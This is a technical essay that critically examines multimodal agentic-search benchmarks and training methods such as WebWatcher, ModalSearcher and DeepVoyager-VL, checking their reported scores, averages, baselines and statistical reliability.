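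Judges can disagree about why an agent failed even when they label the same runs with the same categories. *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (Wu, Gao and Yang, 2026) ran four models on 200 MMSearch-Plus questions and used language models to label the runs. On a sample of 100, judges from two model families agreed 98% of the time on whether the answer was correct, but only 25% of the time on "modality shortcut", the paper's label for answering without making enough use of the picture.

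Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It was 0.031 for this label, which makes the chance agreement about 0.226. Chance agreement that low on a yes-or-no label is possible only if one judge applied the label to more than three-quarters of the runs and the other to fewer than a quarter. A published share for this label would therefore depend heavily on which judge was used.

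The definition is debatable because a run can qualify if the agent makes no image-related tool calls, and an agent that correctly reads a banner and searches for its words makes none. Wu, Gao and Yang also reran 208 correct runs with a blank white image, and only two answers were still correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of shortcut labels, but it lost 73 of its 75 correct answers in this test, so it was evidently using the pictures. It tended to recognize them without a reverse image search, which is a problem only when it misidentifies them.

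The four models probably differ in some ways. The same main judge labeled failures for all of them, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the individual failure rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o failed mostly by citing pages that didn't support their claims or by following text that contradicted the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rates of both errors.

With access to reverse image search, the three weaker models received fewer shortcut labels and more of the other two failure labels. For GPT-4o, shortcuts fell by 23.2 points, while unsupported citations rose by 18.9. Part of the increase is unavoidable, because an agent can misuse a page only after retrieving it.

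These rates also exclude runs that ended without an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the limit of ten tool calls in 76 of its 200 runs and gave a wrong answer in about 48, so the rates leave out most of its failures. The number of runs that reached the limit fits the view in *BrowseComp-V3* that planning holds stronger models back, but ten calls may just be too few for these questions.

To compare why two agents fail, a tester should have two people label the same runs without knowing which agent produced them, include the unfinished runs, and publish how often the labels agree. If each agent has 100 failures, a label applied to about half of an agent's failures has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

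### Does more visual work lower the score?

*BrowseComp-V3* also claims that performance drops substantially as the visual work increases from level 1 to levels 2 and 3. Its process scores support only part of this:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.618 | 0.553 | 0.579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.571 | 0.535 | 0.519 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 0.619 | 0.565 | 0.584 |
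| MiMo-V2-Flash | 0.378 | 0.264 | 0.342 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.326 | 0.231 | 0.272 |

All five models score highest at level 1, but only Claude's score falls again from level 2 to level 3. Compared with level 1, the average score is 7.3 points lower at level 2 and 4.3 points lower at level 3.

The differences are also small for the number of questions. If a model's process scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.4, which is plausible for a score between 0 and 1, the difference between level 1 (89 questions) and level 3 (71 questions) is uncertain by about 12 points either way. GPT-5.2's difference is 3.8 points. All five models do best at level 1, but this adds less support than it seems to because they answered the same questions. If the level 1 questions happened to have shorter search paths or easier subjects, every model would have benefited.

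Separate process scores for visual and text findings would avoid this problem, because both scores would come from the same questions. If the visual work lowers the scores, the gap between them should grow from level 1 to level 3.

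## Training agents for visual search and judging their scores

A model given image tools may not use them. Qwen3-VL-235B, for example, never ran a reverse image search on VisBrowse-Bench. Developers try to correct this by training models to imitate successful searches, by rewarding searches that end in a correct answer, or both. Their papers often report gains of 15 points or more. To interpret such a gain, a reader needs to know what the training rewarded and how the untrained model was set up.

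### Learning from saved searches

Geng and colleagues trained two versions of WebWatcher from Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. The versions have about 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). WebWatcher can search for text and images, read pages and run Python code, but it has no cropping tool.

To get training examples, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o work through questions with these tools, and saved its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. They then applied three filters:

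- The final answer had to match the reference answer.
- GPT-4o checked each step and rejected runs with invented content, contradictions or unjustified tool calls.
- The run had to include at least three tool calls.

The second filter is meant to catch lucky guesses that pass the first, but it relies on GPT-4o to find faults in its own work. The third filter treats three text searches the same as three image searches. None of the filters checks whether the run needed the picture.

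Geng and colleagues chose the minimum of three calls per run by comparing several settings, training on 8,000 runs at each. The model averaged 10.61% on the image questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, when the minimum was three calls, and 8.69% when it was one. The percentages are consistent with a set of 330 questions, so the difference would be about six answers. They later reported WebWatcher's results on the same test, so choosing the minimum there slightly biases the final score upward.

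Half of the 8,000 runs in the final training set came from BrowseComp-VL's training questions. The rest came from questions about obscure facts and from older collections of hard image questions. Supervised training adjusts the model's parameters to increase

Σ log *p*(next action | image, question, earlier actions and results)

where the sum covers every step of every run. Suppose an image search has just returned the name Tarnholm Lighthouse, and the saved run continues with a text search for its designer. Training makes that text search more probable in the same situation. The model learns to copy GPT-4o's choice, even if another action would have worked better.

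### Rewarding groups of attempts

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts questions itself and training favors the actions that earned high rewards. Geng and colleagues reserved 2,000 questions for this. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt receives the reward

*R* = 0.2*r*_f + 0.8*r*_a

The format score *r*_f is 1 if every tool call has the correct format and 0 otherwise. A language model compares the final answer with the reference and assigns the accuracy score *r*_a, between 0 and 1.

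The training method, group-relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the average for its group. The advantage of attempt *i* is

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − (*R*₁ + … + *R*₁₆) / 16

Suppose four attempts are correct and properly formatted, ten are properly formatted but wrong, and two are wrong and contain a malformed call. Their rewards are 1, 0.2 and 0, and the average is

(4 × 1 + 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0) / 16 = 0.375

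Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. The properly formatted wrong attempts have −0.175 and the malformed ones −0.375. Training makes the actions in the four correct attempts more probable and those in the others less probable, and it limits how far one update can change the model.

With this method, the model learns nothing from a question it gets wrong on every attempt. If all 16 attempts are properly formatted but wrong, every reward equals the average of 0.2, so every advantage is zero. Even a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt will fail all 16 about 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶).

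The reward also doesn't depend on whether the agent uses images. An agent that guesses "flugelhorn" earns the same reward as one that finds the photograph and identifies the instrument correctly. An agent that finds the photograph but mistakes the instrument for a cornet earns 0.2, the same as one that answers wrong without looking. If a question has a shortcut, reinforcement learning can strengthen the agent's tendency to use it.

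Reinforcement learning seems to have achieved little on BrowseComp-VL. Geng and colleagues report that the score was about 0.30 after supervised training and then fluctuated with no clear upward trend. The score on Humanity's Last Exam also fluctuated. Only LiveVQA, a test of current knowledge about pictures, showed a steady rise. In their conference slides, they write that the scores trend upward, but this is true of only one of the three benchmarks.

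Many BrowseComp-VL questions may have been too hard for the agent to answer correctly in any attempt, though the training curves also cover fewer than 40 steps. Skipping supervised training gave much worse results, with malformed tool calls keeping the rewards near zero.

### Checking WebWatcher's results

The table compares WebWatcher-32B with the model it started from. SimpleVQA is a test of factual questions about pictures.

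| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, no tools | Qwen2.5-VL-32B with search | WebWatcher-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-VL | 2.4% | 7.2% | 27.0% |
| MMSearch | 7.6% | 17.5% | 55.3% |
| LiveVQA | 26.3% | 30.5% | 58.7% |
| SimpleVQA | 40.7% | 44.6% | 59.0% |

Geng and colleagues describe the "with search" baselines differently in two versions of their paper. In the preprint, the baselines are two-stage systems that retrieve information and then answer. In the ICLR 2026 version, the scores are the same, but the baselines are models with the same tools as WebWatcher. If the preprint is right, part of the 19.8-point gain on BrowseComp-VL comes from letting the model search repeatedly, which doesn't require training.

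The BrowseComp-VL average is also slightly wrong. WebWatcher-32B scored 28.4% on the 199 level 1 questions and 25.0% on the 200 level 2 questions, so its average should be

(199 × 28.4 + 200 × 25.0) / 399 ≈ 26.7%

Both versions report an average of 27.0%. Most of the other averages in the table fit a weight of about 65% for level 1, as if it had almost twice as many questions as level 2. But the averages for o3 and GPT-4.1, which were added in the conference version, weight the two levels equally.

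With the correct weights, WebWatcher's lead over o3 shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.9, or about seven questions, too few to show that WebWatcher is better. Its gain over Qwen2.5-VL-32B grows from 19.8 points to 20.5, so the error doesn't exaggerate the effect of training. The error has spread to other papers. Yin and colleagues and *DeepVoyager-VL* repeat the 27.0% for WebWatcher-32B, while Huang and colleagues list 26.7%.

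A larger problem is that the reported counts for the human baseline are inconsistent. People scored 33.2% at level 1 and 18.0% at level 2, so WebWatcher-32B appears to beat them on the harder questions. Geng and colleagues write that five annotators completed 40 questions each and that at least two people answered every question. That makes 200 answers, enough to cover only 100 questions twice, but the benchmark has 399. They also count 186 abandoned questions, which would leave 14 finished answers. Either the human test was larger than they describe or the counts are wrong.

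### What newer methods change

Three papers from 2026 train the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and test it with the same tools before and after. They differ mainly in how they choose or build the training questions.

Huang and colleagues adapt the questions to the model in training, a method they call on-policy data evolution. In each round, a generator writes candidate questions and a model attempts them. An automatic analysis then scores the runs and changes the generator's settings for the next round. For example, it adds stricter checks if questions give away their answers.

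For supervised training, a stronger model attempts the questions, and its runs serve as examples to imitate. For reinforcement learning, the model being trained attempts them, and the generator targets questions near the limit of that model's ability. A question the model sometimes gets right produces both positive and negative advantages, so the model can learn from that group of attempts. Hard or expert questions made up 62% of the reinforcement learning set for the 8B model and 94% of the set for a 30B model.

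The 8B model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 24.9% to 36.1% with supervised training, and then to 39.0% with reinforcement learning. The 30B model's average rose from 30.6% to 39.5% and then to 41.5%. Most of the gain in both models came from supervised training. When Huang and colleagues trained on the same amount of data from the original generator, the model did worse on most benchmarks, so adapting the questions probably helped.

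Yin and colleagues build a network of articles and pictures and write questions from random paths through it, so a picture can appear at any point in the search. GPT-5.4 produced about 16,000 runs for supervised training. Reinforcement learning followed on 5,800 further questions, with each attempt compared with the average of the *other* attempts in its group. (In a group of 16, this only multiplies WebWatcher's advantages by 16/15.)

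The resulting agent, ModalSearcher-8B, raised accuracy from 13.6% to 33.4% on VisBrowse-Bench and from 5.5% to 21.3% on BrowseComp-V3. Its average over five other benchmarks rose from 40.7% to 57.0%.

*DeepVoyager-VL* is stricter about where in the search the picture comes. A picture found partway through must supply something that a later search needs, such as a ship's name that is legible in a press photograph but missing from the article. The method trains on 7,000 such runs, plus 20,000 from three other projects, without reinforcement learning. Over ten benchmarks, the 8B model's average rose from 35.3% to 54.8%, and a 30B model's from 40.7% to 58.6%.

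Most of this improvement came from the other projects' data. On three of the benchmarks, the 8B model averaged 19.2% before training, 40.6% after training on the 20,000 runs from those projects, and 46.0% after training on all 27,000. The last 5.4 points may come from the new kind of question or just from the larger training set. Training another copy on 27,000 runs from the other projects would help distinguish these explanations.

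Vision-DeepResearch is one of the three other projects. Its training runs first explore crops of the question's picture and then continue as text searches, according to *DeepVoyager-VL*. Its 30B agent scored 69.6% on MMSearch and 28.5% on MMSearch-Plus, compared with 53.2% and 13.6% for the untrained "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-30B in the same harness. The differences of 16.4 and 14.9 points only approximate the gains from training, because the trained agent apparently started from a different version of the model.

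### Does training increase the use of images?

The best evidence comes from Yin and colleagues, who removed image search and reverse image search from both the untrained model and ModalSearcher-8B. On VisBrowse-Bench, the untrained model lost 2.4 points and ModalSearcher-8B lost 12.1. These losses are close to a multimodal gap, although the page reader could still download images. The trained agent evidently benefits much more from its image tools than the untrained model does.

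Training also improved other skills. In the same results, the untrained model scores 11.2% without the two image tools and ModalSearcher scores 21.3%, so about half of the 19.8-point gain on VisBrowse-Bench remains. Other skills may account for a larger share of the gain, because an agent trained with image tools may work badly without them.

Changing the training data avoids that difficulty. Yin and colleagues trained the same model on three sets of 7,000 runs and then tested each version with every tool:

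| Training runs | MMSearch | BrowseComp-VL | VisBrowse-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 31.6% | 13.6% |
| Text only | 58.7% | 37.9% | 19.5% |
| Images only at the start | 63.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% |
| Images anywhere | 63.0% | 41.9% | 26.6% |

Text-only runs produced 5.9 of the 13 points gained from the full mixture on VisBrowse-Bench. Allowing images later in the search added 5.3 points on that benchmark, or about nine questions, but nothing on MMSearch. This difference fits how the two benchmarks use images.

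After training, ModalSearcher also searches for pictures more often. It used image search on 93.4% of Yin and colleagues' 200 questions that require finding a new picture, up from 37.9%. Its searches targeted 73.6% of the pictures on the intended paths, up from 19.1%. But about half of its image searches still repeated an earlier one.

The score of the 8B agent trained by Huang and colleagues fell from 12.5% to 7.6% on MM-BrowseComp, or from 28 correct answers to 17, when the agent could not reuse images returned by tools.

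*DeepVoyager-VL* also removes visual tools one at a time, but it tests Qwen3.6-35B-A3B without the new training. On BrowseComp-V3, accuracy fell from 39.3% to 32.7% without image search, 33.3% without the tool that opens a picture, and 36.3% without cropping. On VDR-Bench, removing cropping lowered accuracy the most, from 36.0% to 33.0%. These results support the design of the harness, but they don't show whether training made the DeepVoyager-VL agents rely more on images.

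### How to check a claimed gain

Start with the untrained model's score. All three papers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, but they report quite different scores for it, even with tools:

| Benchmark | Huang and colleagues, before → after | Yin and colleagues, before → after | *DeepVoyager-VL*, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSearch | 47.3% → 66.0% | 52.0% → 70.3% | 61.7% → 72.7% |
| BrowseComp-VL | 26.1% → 41.9% | 31.6% → 48.1% | 34.6% → 58.4% |
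| VDR-Bench | 4.2% → 20.4% | 15.2% → 26.2% | 16.8% → 35.0% |

On VDR-Bench, Huang and colleagues' trained agent scores only 3.6 points higher than the untrained model in *DeepVoyager-VL*. Training appears to help within each paper, but subtracting one paper's starting score from another's final score would mostly measure the difference between their harnesses.

Scores for rival agents need the same care. Yin and colleagues list OpenSearch-VL-8B, an agent trained for visual search, at 11.2% on VisBrowse-Bench, lower than Qwen3-VL-8B, which had no such training. The agent may have been tested with tools it wasn't trained to use, in which case its score is weak evidence about its training.

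It also matters whether the test questions came from the same pipeline as the training questions. Yin and colleagues report a gain of 32.3 points on their own test set, compared with 19.8 on VisBrowse-Bench and 15.8 on BrowseComp-V3. They kept the test's articles, pictures and paths separate from the training data, so the agent hadn't seen the answers, but they acknowledge that practicing on questions of the same form may have helped. The two outside benchmarks are better evidence of how the agent would perform on other people's questions.

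A shared pipeline doesn't always explain a large gain. WebWatcher trained partly on BrowseComp-VL questions, but it improved even more on MMSearch.

Scores may also not be comparable when agents had different turn limits. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.6% on VisBrowse-Bench when Zhang and colleagues allowed it 15 turns, and 62.7% in DeepVoyager-VL's harness, which allows 50. The tools differ as well, so the extra turns may explain only part of the gap. On MM-BrowseComp, the 30B DeepVoyager-VL agent leads LMM-Searcher by 30.5% to 30.1%, or about one question, though LMM-Searcher had the higher limit of 100 turns.

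Papers may also use different questions from the same benchmark without making this obvious. Readers can often detect this by checking how many correct answers would produce the reported percentages. In Geng and colleagues' MMSearch results, the untrained Qwen models' scores without tools include 4.09% and 7.60%. These scores match 7 and 13 correct answers out of the 171 image questions, but no whole number of correct answers out of the full 300 would produce them. Huang and colleagues' scores of 59.33%, 61.00% and 69.67% are consistent with the full set. Papers that list WebWatcher, Geng and colleagues' agent, beside newer agents may therefore be comparing scores on different questions.

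The same check works on MMSearch-Plus, which has 311 questions. Huang and colleagues report scores of 17.65%, 29.41% and 28.05%, which fit 39, 65 and 62 correct answers out of 221, but none can come from a single run on 311 questions. GPT-5's 17.2% in the Vision-DeepResearch harness also fits 221 questions but not 311, so some of the wide variation in GPT-5's scores across harnesses may come from which questions were used.

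A reported percentage gain may be relative to the baseline score rather than a difference in percentage points. The conclusion of *DeepVoyager-VL* gives improvements of 55.2% and 44.0% for its two agents, which are gains of 19.5 and 17.9 percentage points.

### Highest scores as of October 2026

The table gives the highest accuracy on eight benchmarks in the papers covered so far.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Model | Harness | Source |
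|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSearch | 83.6% | SimpleSearch-VL-30B-A3B | its developers' own | *DeepVoyager-VL*, from an earlier paper |
| BrowseComp-VL | 68.2% | GPT-5.5 | DeepVoyager-VL | *DeepVoyager-VL* |
| MM-BrowseComp | 51.9% | GPT-5.5 | DeepVoyager-VL | *DeepVoyager-VL* |
| MMSearch-Plus | 52.1% | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepVoyager-VL | *DeepVoyager-VL* |
| VDR-Bench | 42.0% | GPT-5.5 | DeepVoyager-VL | *DeepVoyager-VL* |
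| BrowseComp-V3 | 55.0% | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepVoyager-VL | *DeepVoyager-VL* |
| VisBrowse-Bench | 66.3% | GPT-5.5 | DeepVoyager-VL | *DeepVoyager-VL* |
| VisSearch-Bench | 26.47% | Kimi K3 | ReAct | Wu and colleagues |

Several of the leads are tiny. Kimi K3 solved 54 VisSearch-Bench tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 52. On MMSearch, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 82.7% in DeepVoyager-VL's harness. Their scores are consistent with a run on all 300 questions, but SimpleSearch-VL's is consistent with a run on the 171 that have images, so SimpleSearch-VL's place at the top is uncertain. The VDR-Bench score is consistent with a run on 500 of the 2,000 questions.

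Six of the eight rows come from the same harness and judge. That makes their scores easier to compare with each other, but a lenient judge could have raised all six. If the scores are right, the best agents are now 13 points behind people on BrowseComp-V3, compared with 29 points in the benchmark's own paper.

The papers the table draws on didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, both of which score above 90% on BrowseComp. Wu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on VisSearch-Bench only without tools, and the models scored 4.90% and 6.37% respectively. GPT-5.5 also scored 6.37% without tools but reached 25.49% with them, so the scores for Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are a poor guide to what either could do as an agent.
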